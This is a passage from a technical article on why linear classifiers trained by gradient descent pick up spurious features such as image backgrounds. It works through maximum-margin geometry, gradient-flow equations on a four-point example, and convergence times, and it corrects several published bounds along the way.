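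They did not establish why the lengths grow, but suspected that larger samples include rarer and harder cases. The growth can stop, as it does in a toy problem from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), where the invariant feature has a true margin of 0.1 and the sample margin settles at that value once there are enough points.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, traced the difference to the tails of the distribution. In their model, every group has the same round cloud of noise around its own centre. After multiplication by the label, the majority is centred at (a, b) and the minority at (a, −b), where the first coordinate is shape and the second is background. With many points, each cloud looks roughly like a disc, with radius R_maj for the majority and R_min for the minority. For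 weights of length 1, the closest points of the two groups are at distances

a w_inv + b w_sp − R_maj and a w_inv − b w_sp − R_min

The maximum-margin classifier makes the smaller of these as large as possible, which it does by making them equal if it can. That gives

w_sp = (R_maj − R_min)/(2b)

The weight stops growing when the classifier reaches the direction (a, b), which it would also reach if there were no minority. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this the spurious classifier.

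If the noise is uniform on a disc, both radii approach the same limit as the groups grow, and the maximum-margin classifier converges to the invariant one even if the majority is much larger. With Gaussian noise, the radii keep growing with group size. The largest of a thousand draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 3.2, and the largest of a million about 4.9. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that when the gap between the radii stays above 2b, plus a small allowance for chance, the maximum-margin classifier converges to the spurious one.

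A classifier called "spurious" may still put much more weight on the invariant feature than on the spurious one. In the Gaussian example, where the minority's size is the square root of the majority's (say, a thousand against a million), the proof covers spurious classifiers with w_sp up to about 0.12 times w_inv. The class centres must also move apart as the sample grows for the data to stay separable.

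Their remedy is to discard majority points until the groups are the same size. They tried it with linear classifiers on the four main components of a network's features. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 66% to 89%. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits they sorted by hair colour, it rose from 40% to 83%. The features did have tails, unlike a uniform distribution. But equalising the groups also removes statistical skew, so these gains don't show how much of the original failure was geometric.

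### Many weak cues

Geometric skew occurs only when one group is easier than the other. But with enough spurious features, the maximum-margin classifier can fail even when every animal has the same shape value.

Suppose that x_inv = y as before, but that there are D spurious features instead of one. Each is +1 or −1 and independently agrees with the label with probability at least (1 + c)/2, for some constant c above zero. On average, the agreements exceed the disagreements by at least cD. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, with probability 1 − δ the excess is at least

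cD − √(2D ln(m/δ))

on all m training points at once. If D is at least 8 ln(m/δ)/c², this is no less than cD/2. A classifier that gives each spurious feature the weight 1/√D, so that its length is 1, then separates the data with every point at a distance of at least c√D/2.

Let M be the largest distance achievable with the spurious features alone. The shape gives every point a distance of 1. A classifier of length 1 that puts weight α on shape and √(1 − α²) on the spurious features can therefore reach a distance of α + √(1 − α²) M, which is largest when the two weights are in the ratio 1 to M. So in the maximum-margin classifier

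‖w_sp‖/w_inv = M ≥ c√D/2

This is Proposition 1 of Nagarajan and colleagues, except that their printed condition on D is too weak. For cues that are right 60% of the time (c = 0.2), 1,000 training points and δ = 0.01, the argument requires about 2,300 features, and the combined norm of the spurious weights is then at least 4.8 times that of the weight on shape. The printed condition would allow 12 features, but a majority vote among 12 such cues is wrong or tied on a third of points.

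The four-point proof extends to this problem if the training data contain every combination of cues, because then, whatever the signs of the cues' weights, there is some point for which every cue pushes the classifier towards the wrong label. Covering every combination takes two pictures for one cue, but no dataset could be large enough for 2,300 cues. Nagarajan and colleagues also built an image version by adding a second layer of faint pixels to each MNIST digit, with each pixel agreeing with the label 55% or 60% of the time. When they reversed all these pixels at test time, a neural network's accuracy fell to zero.

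### Features that come mixed

The maximum margin is a distance, so it depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. Rotating the inputs preserves distances, so it doesn't affect whether the maximum-margin classifier is the invariant one, but other ways of mixing the inputs can.

In the earlier example of mixing, x_inv = y and x_sp = ±0.5, and the classifier sees x_inv and the sum x_inv + x_sp. Multiplied by their labels, the points are (1, 1.5) when the background agrees with the label and (1, 0.5) when it disagrees. The shortest vector with a margin of at least 1 on the second kind is (0.8, 0.4), and it gives the first kind a margin of 1.4. In terms of the original features, this classifier computes

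0.8 x_inv + 0.4 (x_inv + x_sp) = 1.2 x_inv + 0.4 x_sp

The maximum-margin classifier fails when an opposing background exceeds 3 in size. The correlation does not cause this, since the solution is the same at p = 0.5, where the background carries no information about the label. The invariant classifier, which ignores the second input, also separates the data, but its margin is 1 instead of 1.12.

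### When no separating classifier is safe

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that sometimes no rule for choosing among the separating classifiers, maximum-margin or otherwise, picks the invariant one. The result covers every learning algorithm that separates its training data with a positive margin, even one that is given the environment each example came from.

In their model, the input is a point in d dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² in every direction and mean

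y μ_c + y θ μ_s

The invariant signal is μ_c, and the spurious signal, at right angles to it, is μ_s. The parameter θ, between −1 and 1, is how strongly the spurious signal follows the label. The first training environment has N₁ examples and θ = 1, and the second has N₂ examples and a different value, θ₂. The *robust error* of a classifier is its error at the worst possible θ.

The theorem has the form "for any required margin, there is a problem on which this happens". For sample sizes above 65 and any positive margin up to a limit (about a quarter of the typical input length divided by √N, where N = N₁ + N₂), and as long as θ₂ is not too negative, Wald and colleagues choose the signal strengths and the dimension so that the following hold, each with probability at least 99%:

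1. A two-stage algorithm that doesn't have to separate the training data has a robust error as small as desired.
2. The average of the label-multiplied training points separates the data with the required margin.
3. Any classifier that an algorithm learns from the data, and that separates them with the required margin, has a robust error of at least one half.

The construction assumes that the dimension is far larger than the number of examples N, at least of order N². It also assumes that both signals are weak compared with the total noise in an input, and that the spurious signal is stronger than the invariant one by a constant factor, or by more if the second environment is large or the required margin is small. Finally, both signals point in random directions that are not given to the algorithm.

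The proof has two steps. Any part of the weight vector outside the span of the training points is useless, because the data say nothing about how the signals point there, and a guess in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to both. The classifier is therefore effectively a combination of the training points, Σ β_i y_i x_i. In such high dimensions the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles too. To give example i its margin, the classifier mostly has to use that example's own noise, so β_i can't be small. But each example from the first environment also carries a copy of μ_s, and N₁ of these copies add up. Relative to the invariant signal, the classifier's response to the spurious signal is at least of order

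(‖μ_s‖² / ‖μ_c‖²) · N₁γ/√N₂

where γ is the required margin as a fraction of the typical input length. Once the ratio of responses reaches 1, some θ makes the spurious signal cancel the invariant one, and the classifier does no better than a coin toss.

Here, for a small enough target error, the invariant classifier with weight vector μ_c separates the training set with probability above 99%, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the many other separators.

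This is consistent with the four-point proof, where a minority point has only two coordinates and the classifier can reach the required margin on it only by lowering the weight on the background or raising the weight on shape. In the Gaussian model, each minority point has thousands of coordinates of private noise. The classifier can use those to fit the point without changing the background weight, so the margin constraint no longer forces w_sp to zero. The 298 noise coordinates in the experiment of Puli and colleagues had the same effect on a smaller scale. The random directions also matter, because if μ_c were fixed, an algorithm that always returned it would succeed.

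Wald and colleagues simulated the model with 800 examples at θ = 1 and 100 at θ = 0. In low dimensions, five methods designed to produce invariant classifiers had much higher robust accuracy than ERM. As the dimension grew, all five began to fit the training data perfectly, and their advantage shrank. One of them, invariant risk minimisation, became practically identical to ERM.

The two-stage algorithm kept its robust accuracy. It first fits one classifier per environment on half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining these classifiers, under the constraint that positive examples get the same average score in both environments. Two weights are too few to memorise the data, so the constraint has an effect. On Waterbirds, a penalty for unequal error rates between backgrounds stopped working for an ordinary linear classifier at around 1,000 features, when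 the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly. In a two-stage version, the same penalty reduced the gap in error rates by 20% on average, whatever the number of features.

The invariant classifier can be hard to find even if we give up perfect separation. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which a single direction carries the invariant signal and exhaustive search can identify it from a moderate number of examples. If a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume, no polynomial-time algorithm can find that direction even approximately.

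## Why does gradient descent pick up the spurious feature at the start?

The four-point problem has no geometric skew, so gradient descent must converge to the invariant classifier. It starts in a different direction, though, because its first steps depend on the size of each group rather than the geometry of the problem.

### The first update is an average

Suppose that both weights start at zero. Every margin is then zero and every point has the same exponential loss, e⁰ = 1, so all points pull on the weights equally hard. The downhill direction is the plain average of the label-multiplied points:

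p (1, B) + (1 − p) (1, −B) = (1, (2p − 1)B)

With p = 0.9 and B = 1, this direction is (1, 0.8), about 39 degrees from the invariant direction. Nagarajan and colleagues identify this early error as the way gradient descent picks up the spurious correlation. At p = 0.5, the two groups' contributions to the spurious component cancel, so the error does not occur.

The tilt comes from the statistical skew, which changes only how many copies of each point the data contains. With one copy of each of the four points, the average is (1, 0). Adding eight more copies of each majority point changes the average to (1, 0.8).

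Small networks have a similar factor to 2p − 1. According to *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), a spurious feature's contribution to a two-layer network's output during the first iterations grows linearly with the amount of correlation.

### The equations for any background strength

Write s = B w_sp for the amount that the background adds to the margin of a majority point and takes away from the margin of a minority point. The loss is then a product of two factors, one for the shape and one for the background:

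L = e^(−w_inv) · (p e^(−s) + (1 − p) e^s)

Under gradient flow the weights obey

dw_inv/dt = e^(−w_inv) (p e^(−s) + (1 − p) e^s)

dw_sp/dt = B e^(−w_inv) (p e^(−s) − (1 − p) e^s)

The second equation has a factor of B because a larger input produces a larger gradient. The classifier then multiplies w_sp by an input of size B, so s changes at B times the rate of w_sp. Doubling the background signal therefore quadruples the speed at which the background starts to influence the margins, even though it adds no information about the label.

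### When the minority goes wrong first

The margin of a minority point is w_inv − s. At the start, w_inv grows at rate 1 and s at rate B²(2p − 1), so the minority margin changes at rate

1 − B²(2p − 1)

The first steps of training push the cow on sand to the wrong side of the boundary if (2p − 1)B² is greater than 1. This never happens when B = 1, because 2p − 1 is below 1 whenever there is a minority. With p = 0.9 it happens once B exceeds 1.12, and with p = 0.6 once B exceeds 2.24.

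Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition of the same form for very wide networks. They also test it on a linear model with four points like these, and report that the minority's peak loss changes where B(2p − 1) passes 1. The B should be squared, because the feature strengths in their theorem are products of two inputs, which for a linear model makes them squares of the input sizes. At p = 0.9 the two thresholds for B are close (1.25 without the square, 1.12 with it), but at p = 0.6 they are 5 and 2.24.

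Their more general result lets the strength of each feature vary from point to point, and gives the squared version when all points are alike. The margin of a minority point initially changes at a rate equal to its own shape signal times the average shape signal, minus its own background signal times the average net background signal. Suppose B = 1, p = 0.9 and the average shape signal is 1, and consider a cow on sand whose outline is half as clear as average. Its margin changes at 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.3, so the classifier gets this cow wrong at first, while it gets typical cows on sand right.

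Several background cues add up, each contributing its own B²(2p − 1) for or against a point. Cues too weak to flip a point individually can therefore flip it together.

### The path through weight space

The two rates contain the same factor e^(−w_inv), so dividing one by the other removes it, along with time. What remains is simplest in terms of the number

u* = ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

which is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for p = 0.9. With the hyperbolic functions sinh x = (e^x − e^(−x))/2 and cosh x = (e^x + e^(−x))/2, the two brackets become

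p e^(−s) + (1 − p) e^s = 2√(p(1 − p)) cosh(u* − s)

p e^(−s) − (1 − p) e^s = 2√(p(1 − p)) sinh(u* − s)

Their ratio is a hyperbolic tangent, so

ds/dw_inv = B² tanh(u* − s)

Starting from zero weights, the solution is

sinh(u* − B w_sp) = sinh(u*) e^(−B² w_inv)

We can check this by taking the logarithm of both sides and differentiating with respect to w_inv. The right side becomes −B², and the left side becomes −(ds/dw_inv)/tanh(u* − s), which also equals −B². At the start, the slope ds/dw_inv is B² tanh(u*), which agrees with the first update because tanh(u*) = 2p − 1.

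The right side of the solution is positive and shrinks towards zero as w_inv grows, so s = B w_sp rises steadily towards u* without reaching it. The slope of s against w_inv falls as s rises, so the spurious ratio r = s/w_inv is largest in the first instant, when it equals B²(2p − 1), and declines from then on. A classifier that gets the minority right in the first instant therefore never gets it wrong later.

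### An example: p = 0.9 and B = 2

Here B²(2p − 1) = 3.2, so the classifier starts out well on the wrong side of r = 1. Since sinh(ln 3) = 4/3, the path is

sinh(1.10 − 2 w_sp) = (4/3) e^(−4 w_inv)

| Time t | w_inv | B w_sp | Minority margin | Loss on a minority point | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.84 | −0.43 | 1.54 | 0.41 |
| 3.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
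| 10.5 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.081 |
| 89 | 4 | 1.10 | 2.90 | 0.055 | 0.011 |

The minority margin is lowest in the second row. By then the average loss has fallen by more than half, but the loss on the cow on sand has risen by half. The classifier gets the minority right only once w_inv exceeds B w_sp, at w_inv ≈ 1.08 and t ≈ 3.1, which takes about 3,100 steps with a step size of 0.001.

*Learning from Failure* (2020) describes a similar pattern in trained networks. The loss on examples that conflict with an easily learned bias rose at first, and started to fall only once the loss on the other examples was near zero. In the four-point example, the corresponding loss starts to fall earlier, when a majority point still has a loss of 0.29.

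How long can this early phase last? The background contributes less than u*, so the phase is over by the time w_inv reaches u*, however large B is. The growth rate of w_inv is always at least 2√(p(1 − p)) e^(−w_inv), and integrating that gives an upper limit on the time:

1/(2(1 − p)) − 1/(2√(p(1 − p)))

This is 3.3 for p = 0.9, so the example with B = 2 is already close to the worst case. It is 45 for p = 0.99 and 484 for p = 0.999. The time a minority spends on the wrong side grows roughly in proportion to its rarity, but for any fixed p this phase is short compared with the later logarithmic approach to the invariant classifier.

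With B = 1 there is no such phase. The background's contribution grows more slowly, reaching 0.63 at w_inv = 1 and 1.07 at w_inv = 4, but it approaches the same limit of 1.10. The strength of the background therefore determines how quickly its contribution builds up, while the correlation alone determines how large it becomes. (The weight itself approaches u*/B, so a stronger background ends up with a smaller weight.)

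### Outgrown, not unlearned

The limit u* is the weight that gradient descent would give the background if it were the only input. In that case, the average exponential loss for a background weight s would be p e^(−s) + (1 − p) e^s, which is smallest at s = u*. The loss in the full problem is this same expression, with s = w_sp, multiplied by e^(−w_inv). The extra factor scales both pulls on w_sp equally, so it changes how fast w_sp moves but not where it settles. In effect, gradient descent fits the background as if the shape were not there, but more and more slowly as w_inv grows.

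At u*, the total pulls of the majority and minority points balance. With p = 0.9, there are nine majority points for each minority point, so each minority point has to pull nine times as hard as each majority point. Its margin therefore has to be lower by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which is 2u*. Both margins grow as training continues, but the gap stays, because if it shrank, the majority's total pull would exceed the minority's and widen it again.

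Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that later gradients may eventually get rid of the spurious component absorbed at the start, although this takes exponentially long. For exponential loss from zero weights, the equations show something different: no later gradient ever reduces w_sp. The spurious ratio goes to zero only because w_inv keeps growing while w_sp stands still. Their own appendix proves that w_sp always increases when B = 1. (A dropped factor of ½ makes the limit appear there as ln(p/(1 − p)), twice its true value.)

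The result also holds when shape values vary between animals. In the same appendix, Nagarajan and colleagues consider any easy task in which the invariant features have the same distribution in both groups of the training set. The shape factor in the equation for w_sp then becomes an average of e^(−margin) over the shapes, but the background factor is unchanged. So w_sp still rises from zero and cannot cross u*/B.

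In the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, this leftover is the background part of the bounded residual.

### Starting from the invariant classifier

The first-step argument might suggest that a better starting point would avoid the trouble. Suppose that someone starts gradient descent at an invariant classifier that already gets everything right, with w_inv = 3 and w_sp = 0, on the problem with p = 0.9 and B = 1. The majority still outnumbers the minority, and at w_sp = 0 all margins are still equal, so the next update again has a positive background part. The path is the same curve shifted along the shape axis:

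sinh(u* − w_sp) = sinh(u*) e^(−(w_inv − 3))

The spurious ratio now rises from zero to about 0.18 at t ≈ 200, then starts to fall. This peak is much lower than the initial ratio of 0.8 from zero weights, but gradient descent has still made an invariant classifier worse.

If the weight on the background starts too high, with B w_sp above u*, the minority's pull is stronger and the weight falls, but only until B w_sp reaches u*. It falls to zero only at p = 0.5, where u* is zero.

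### What logistic loss changes

At zero weights, the slope of the logistic loss is −½ for every point, so the first update has the same direction as before but half the length. The condition for the minority to be misclassified at first is still B²(2p − 1) > 1.

The difference appears when the minority resists. Under exponential loss, a point pulls harder without limit as its margin becomes more negative. Under logistic loss its pull is 1/(1 + e^m), which can never exceed 1. The loss also no longer splits into a shape factor and a background factor, so the value of s at which the two groups balance depends on w_inv:

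p (1 + e^(w_inv − s)) = (1 − p) (1 + e^(w_inv + s))

At w_inv = 0 the solution is the full log-odds, s = 2u* = ln(p/(1 − p)), or 2.20 for p = 0.9. At this value, a classifier that uses only the background would give "cow" a probability of exactly p on grass. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a simplified model of one neuron trained with logistic loss and find that the majority margin also settles at the full log-odds when the invariant signal contributes nothing. As w_inv grows, the balance point falls from 2u* towards u*, because logistic and exponential loss are nearly the same for large margins.

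The spurious weight can therefore overshoot and come back. For B = 1 the two margins can be solved separately. The majority margin M and the minority margin m satisfy

M + e^M = 2pt + 1

m + e^m = 2(1 − p)t + 1

and w_sp is half the difference between M and m. For p = 0.9, this rises to 1.14 at t ≈ 56 and then declines towards 1.10, an overshoot of 4%. Nagarajan and colleagues derive the same two equations but conclude from them that w_sp has an upper bound of ½ ln((1 − p)/p). The fraction is upside down, and turning it over gives u*, which the solution exceeds. The error is harmless for their main point, since w_sp still stays bounded while w_inv grows.

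The overshoot is larger with a stronger background. In a numerical solution of the logistic equations for p = 0.9 and B = 2, B w_sp peaks at about 1.53, some 39% above u*, when w_inv is about 1.1. The classifier misclassifies the minority until t ≈ 9, when w_inv ≈ 1.48, which is about three times as long as under exponential loss. After the peak, gradient descent removes part of what it picked up, so the remark about later gradients is partly right for logistic loss, the loss that people use in practice. But it removes only the excess over u*, and w_inv still has to grow larger than the rest.

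## How long does it take to reach the invariant classifier?

In the four-point problem with B = 1 and p = 0.9, gradient flow needs a training time of about 10⁴⁸ to reduce the spurious ratio r to 0.01, which is longer than anyone can train. The leftover weight on the background causes no errors on the four points themselves, so whether it matters depends on the test data.

### The exact solution

For B = 1 the equations for the weights have a simple exact solution. Write M = w_inv + w_sp for the margin of a majority point and m = w_inv − w_sp for that of a minority point. Adding and subtracting the two equations of gradient flow under exponential loss gives

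dM/dt = 2p e^(−M)

dm/dt = 2(1 − p) e^(−m)

Each group's margin now depends only on that group. The reason is geometric: the label-multiplied points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so a step along one of them leaves the other's margin unchanged. The first equation also means that e^M grows at the constant rate 2p. It starts at 1, because the weights start at zero. The same goes for e^m with the rate 2(1 − p), so

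w_inv + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_inv − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

and the spurious ratio is

r = w_sp / w_inv = (M − m) / (M + m)

Nagarajan and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix. For p = 0.9 it gives the values below. The last column comes from solving the corresponding logistic equations numerically.

| Training time t | w_inv | w_sp | Average loss | r | r, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
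| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.081 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.0097 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 10⁴ | 8.70 | 1.10 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10⁶ | 13.3 | 1.10 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 10¹² | 27.1 | 1.10 | 10⁻¹² | 0.041 | 0.041 |

From t = 10⁶ to t = 10¹², the loss falls by a factor of a million, while r only halves. With a step size of 0.001, reaching t = 10⁶ takes a billion steps.

### The wait for a small ratio

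Late in training, w_sp has practically reached its limit u* = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), and the 1s inside the logarithms no longer matter. The weight on the shape is then close to ln(2√(p(1 − p)) t). Setting u*/w_inv equal to a target value of r and solving for t gives

t ≈ (p/(1 − p))^(1/(2r)) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

For p = 0.9 this is 3^(1/r)/0.6. The approximation is poor for short times, so the two shortest times in the next table come from the exact formula.

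| Target r | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 9.8 × 10⁴ | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | 53 | 5.8 × 10⁹ | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.01 | 6.5 × 10⁸ | 8.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

A computer that had taken 10¹⁸ steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. Raising the step size from 0.001 to 1 would cut the steps needed by a factor of a thousand, but this makes no practical difference to the last two entries in the bottom row.

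The correlation has such a large effect because the odds p/(1 − p) are raised to the power 1/(2r). Going from p = 0.9 to p = 0.99 raises the odds from 9 to 99, which more than doubles their logarithm, so the training time is more than squared.

The strength of the background, B, hardly affects how long it takes to reach the invariant classifier, because for any B, B w_sp approaches the same u* and w_inv approaches the same curve. At t = 89, r is about 0.27 for both B = 1 and B = 2.

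### Where the constant comes from

The value of u* also follows from the general theorem of Soudry and colleagues. When the support vectors span the data, as they do here, the theorem's residual converges to the vector w̃ from its proof.

In the four-point problem, ŵ = (1, 0) has to be a combination of (1, B) and (1, −B). The background parts cancel only if the two groups contribute equally, with a total coefficient of ½ each. This gives one condition per group:

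p e^(−(w̃_inv + B w̃_sp)) = ½

(1 − p) e^(−(w̃_inv − B w̃_sp)) = ½

Dividing one by the other gives B w̃_sp = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is u*. Multiplying them gives w̃_inv = ½ ln(4p(1 − p)). So for large t

r ≈ u* / (ln t + ½ ln(4p(1 − p)))

or, more roughly, u*/ln t. For p = 0.9 and t = 10⁶, the rough version gives 0.080 instead of 0.083.

### The theorem for richer data

Because real animals don't all have the same shape value, Nagarajan and colleagues prove a version of the result for any task that meets their five conditions, with any number of invariant features. The already known 1/log t rate of convergence holds for every separable dataset, so it doesn't explain why a stronger correlation should mean slower convergence, but their theorem gives a bound that also depends on p.

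It assumes a linear classifier without an intercept, trained from zero weights by gradient flow on the exponential loss. It also assumes that the invariant features have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority groups of the training set. This removes any geometric skew, so the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. Scale that classifier so that its smallest margin on the training set is 1, and let K be its largest. Then for every training point, up to constant factors and for large enough t,

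ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (K ln(t + 1)) ≤ B w_sp / |w_inv · x_inv| ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(t + 1)

where c = 2(2K − 1)/B². The quantity in the middle is the spurious ratio for an individual point: how much the background contributes to its score, relative to the shape. Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5.

The proof of the upper bound divides an upper limit on the background's contribution by a lower limit on the shape's. The background's contribution, B w_sp, can't exceed u*. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the shape's contribution to a point's margin grows like log t times that point's margin under the maximum-margin classifier, which is at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues halve this to allow for the residual, so the shape contributes at least ½ ln(t + 1). The upper bound is therefore 2u*/ln(t + 1).

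The lower bound needs the opposite: w_sp must not stay close to zero, and the shape's contribution must not grow too fast. By the same theorem, the shape contributes at most 2K ln(t + 1) to any margin late in training. Every point's pull therefore still contains a factor of at least 1/(t + 1)^(2K), which gives

dw_sp/dt ≥ B (p e^(−B w_sp) − √(p(1 − p))) / (t + 1)^(2K)

The bracket is positive at w_sp = 0 if p is above 0.5, so gradient descent pushes w_sp up. The factor (t + 1)^(−2K) shrinks so fast that the total push is finite, but it is enough to raise B w_sp to at least ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))]. Dividing by 2K ln(t + 1) gives the lower bound. (The proof applies the late-training estimate from t = 0 onwards, where it can fail. Starting the integral later repairs this at the cost of a smaller constant.)

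The lower bound is quite loose, because it treats every training point as if it were the one farthest from the boundary. It also levels off as p approaches 1, while u* grows without limit. A short argument gives the exact leftover. If R is the length of the longest input, the gradient is never longer than R times the loss, so the loss can't fall faster than about 1/(R²t). Bao's lower bound on the loss works the same way. The shape factor in the equation for w_sp, the average of e^(−w_inv · x_inv) over the training points with each shape's sign matched to its label, is at least as large as the loss. Its integral over time is therefore infinite, so B w_sp can't stop below u*.

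So on every dataset that the theorem covers, the background's contribution converges to the same u* as in the four-point problem. A training point whose margin under the maximum-margin classifier is k has a spurious ratio of about u*/(k ln t). This ratio is largest for the points closest to the boundary, which have k = 1.

In slides about the paper, Nagarajan and colleagues summarize the theorem as the level of spurious correlation divided by log t. This level is best measured by the log-odds of p, not p itself.

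### Tighter bounds in two dimensions

For the four-point problem with B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues also give bounds that don't rely on the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. Under exponential loss,

ln((1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p)) / ln(1 + 3 max(t, 1)) ≤ r ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(1 + 2t)

The lower bound uses the fact that w_sp always grows, so after t = 1 it is at least as large as it was at t = 1. The proof also needs an upper limit on w_inv, and the printed version of this step contains an error. It expands the product of 1 + 2pt and 1 + 2(1 − p)t as 1 + 2t + 4p(1 − p)t, but the last term should have t² instead of t. With the printed expression, w_inv would grow only half as fast as it does. The stated bound is still correct because the growth of w_sp after t = 1 makes up for the difference.

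Under logistic loss, the bounds for large t are

½ ln(2/(3 − 2p)) / ln(t + 1) ≤ r ≤ ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(0.5t + 1)

The printed upper bound swaps p and 1 − p, which would make it negative for every p above 0.5. With the swap corrected, the bound holds for large t only if p is below about 0.933. The proof assumes that w_inv is at least ln(0.5t + 1), but w_inv is close to ln(2√(p(1 − p)) t), and 2√(p(1 − p)) falls below 0.5 when the minority is very small. Replacing 0.5 with a smaller constant would fix the bound without changing the 1/ln t rate.

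For p = 0.9 and t = 10⁶, where the true ratio is 0.083 under either loss, the bounds come to:

| Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| General theorem, with the constants from its proof | 0.008 | 0.159 |
| Two dimensions, exponential loss | 0.057 | 0.151 |
| Two dimensions, logistic loss (corrected) | 0.018 | 0.084 |

### What slow convergence looks like in practice

In the simulation where the background's share of the weight seemed to settle above zero, Nagarajan and colleagues used logistic loss, a step size of 0.001 and random batches of 32 drawn from 2,048 points. They plotted the share as w_sp/√(w_inv² + w_sp²), which is close to r when r is small.

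The curves look flat because r falls very slowly. One pass over 2,048 points in batches of 32 takes 64 steps, which adds only 0.064 to the training time t. After 10,000 passes, t is 640, and the logistic equations give r = 0.187 for p = 0.9. Another 10,000 passes only bring r down to 0.167, so someone watching the curve could easily conclude that it had converged to a positive value.

The equations describe the same problem as the simulation, except for the randomness of the batches, so the simulation isn't independent evidence for the theory. A second experiment, closer to a real task, uses the obesity dataset, again with public transport as the spurious feature. This time Nagarajan and colleagues gave both groups the same number of distinct people, then duplicated members of the majority until it made up 75% of the 500 training points in one dataset and 85% in the other. The duplicates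 don't change the maximum-margin classifier, which hardly uses the spurious feature.

Training used logistic loss with a step size of 0.01 and ran for up to 10,000 passes, far more than the classifier needed to label every training point correctly. The share of the weight on public transport slowly approached its final value near zero, and did so more slowly in the dataset with the larger majority. This agrees with the theory, under which the leftover contribution u* would be 0.55 for the 75% majority and 0.87 for the 85% majority if the theorem's assumptions held exactly.

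### What the leftover weight costs

For B = 1, both margins are positive for all t > 0, so the classifier gets all four points right, however often each occurs at test time.

The leftover does affect the loss. For p = 0.9, if the correlation reversed at test time, the average exponential loss late in training would be about 4.6 times as high as on the training data.

The classifier makes errors only when an opposing background is more than 1/r times as strong as in training. For p = 0.9, this threshold rises from 2.2 at t = 10 to 3.8 at t = 100, 7.9 at t = 10⁴ and 12 at t = 10⁶.

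The first row of the table of waiting times is therefore the time needed to withstand an opposing background ten times as strong as in training, and the last row is the time for one a hundred times as strong. With p = 0.9, the time is about 3^(1/r)/0.6, so it triples each time the opposing background's strength increases by an amount equal to the training strength. Someone who expects backgrounds at most twice as strong as in training can stop at t ≈ 7.

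A faint shape has the same effect as a strong background. If a test cow's outline is *a* times as clear as those in training, an opposing background of ordinary strength causes an error when *a* is less than *r*. At *t* = 100, this happens when the outline is less than about a quarter as clear as in training.

### When only w_sp = 0 will do

Ahuja and colleagues prove a general result about when relying on the spurious feature is harmless. In their model, the label is the sign of a linear function of the invariant features, except that a fixed fraction q of labels are flipped at random. The classifier's input is an invertible linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features. The distributions of both kinds of feature may change arbitrarily between training and test, but the labelling rule stays the same. The lowest achievable worst-case error is then q.

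The *support* of a feature is the set of values that it actually takes. The theorem assumes that the invariant features are bounded in training, that the labelling rule separates them with a positive margin, and that they take no new values at test time. The spurious features are also bounded in training. What happens next depends on their values at test time:

- If every combination of invariant and spurious values at test time already occurs in training, any classifier with the lowest possible training error also has the lowest possible error in every test environment. This includes classifiers that rely on the spurious feature.
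- If the spurious features can take values outside their training support, no classifier that relies on them is safe, and minimising the training error doesn't rule out such classifiers.

The first part holds because a classifier with the lowest training error must follow the labelling rule on every combination that occurs in training, so it makes no mistakes in a test environment that only changes how often these combinations occur. Training must include the combinations themselves, not just each animal and each background. At p = 1, training includes cows, camels, grass and sand, but no cow on sand. A classifier that uses only the background then makes no training errors and gets every cow on sand wrong. In the four-point problem, the minority points supply the missing combinations.

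For the second part, if the background can be arbitrarily extreme, any nonzero w_sp is enough for failure, because a sufficiently extreme background outweighs any shape. If there is a known limit on the background, the threshold of 1/r applies instead, and a small positive r is acceptable.

How long we need to train therefore depends on the test environment we expect. With p = 0.9 and B = 2, training until t ≈ 3.1 under exponential loss is enough if the test environment consists of the same four points. If the background can take any value, no finite training time is enough, because w_sp is never zero.

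More training environments don't help either, even with invariant risk minimisation, which is designed to use them. This method looks for a representation of the inputs on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. But in the four-point problem, every classifier that gets all four points right meets this requirement, whatever the value of p in each environment, so even infinitely many environments don't single out w_sp = 0. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an information-bottleneck penalty, which favours classifiers whose output varies less.

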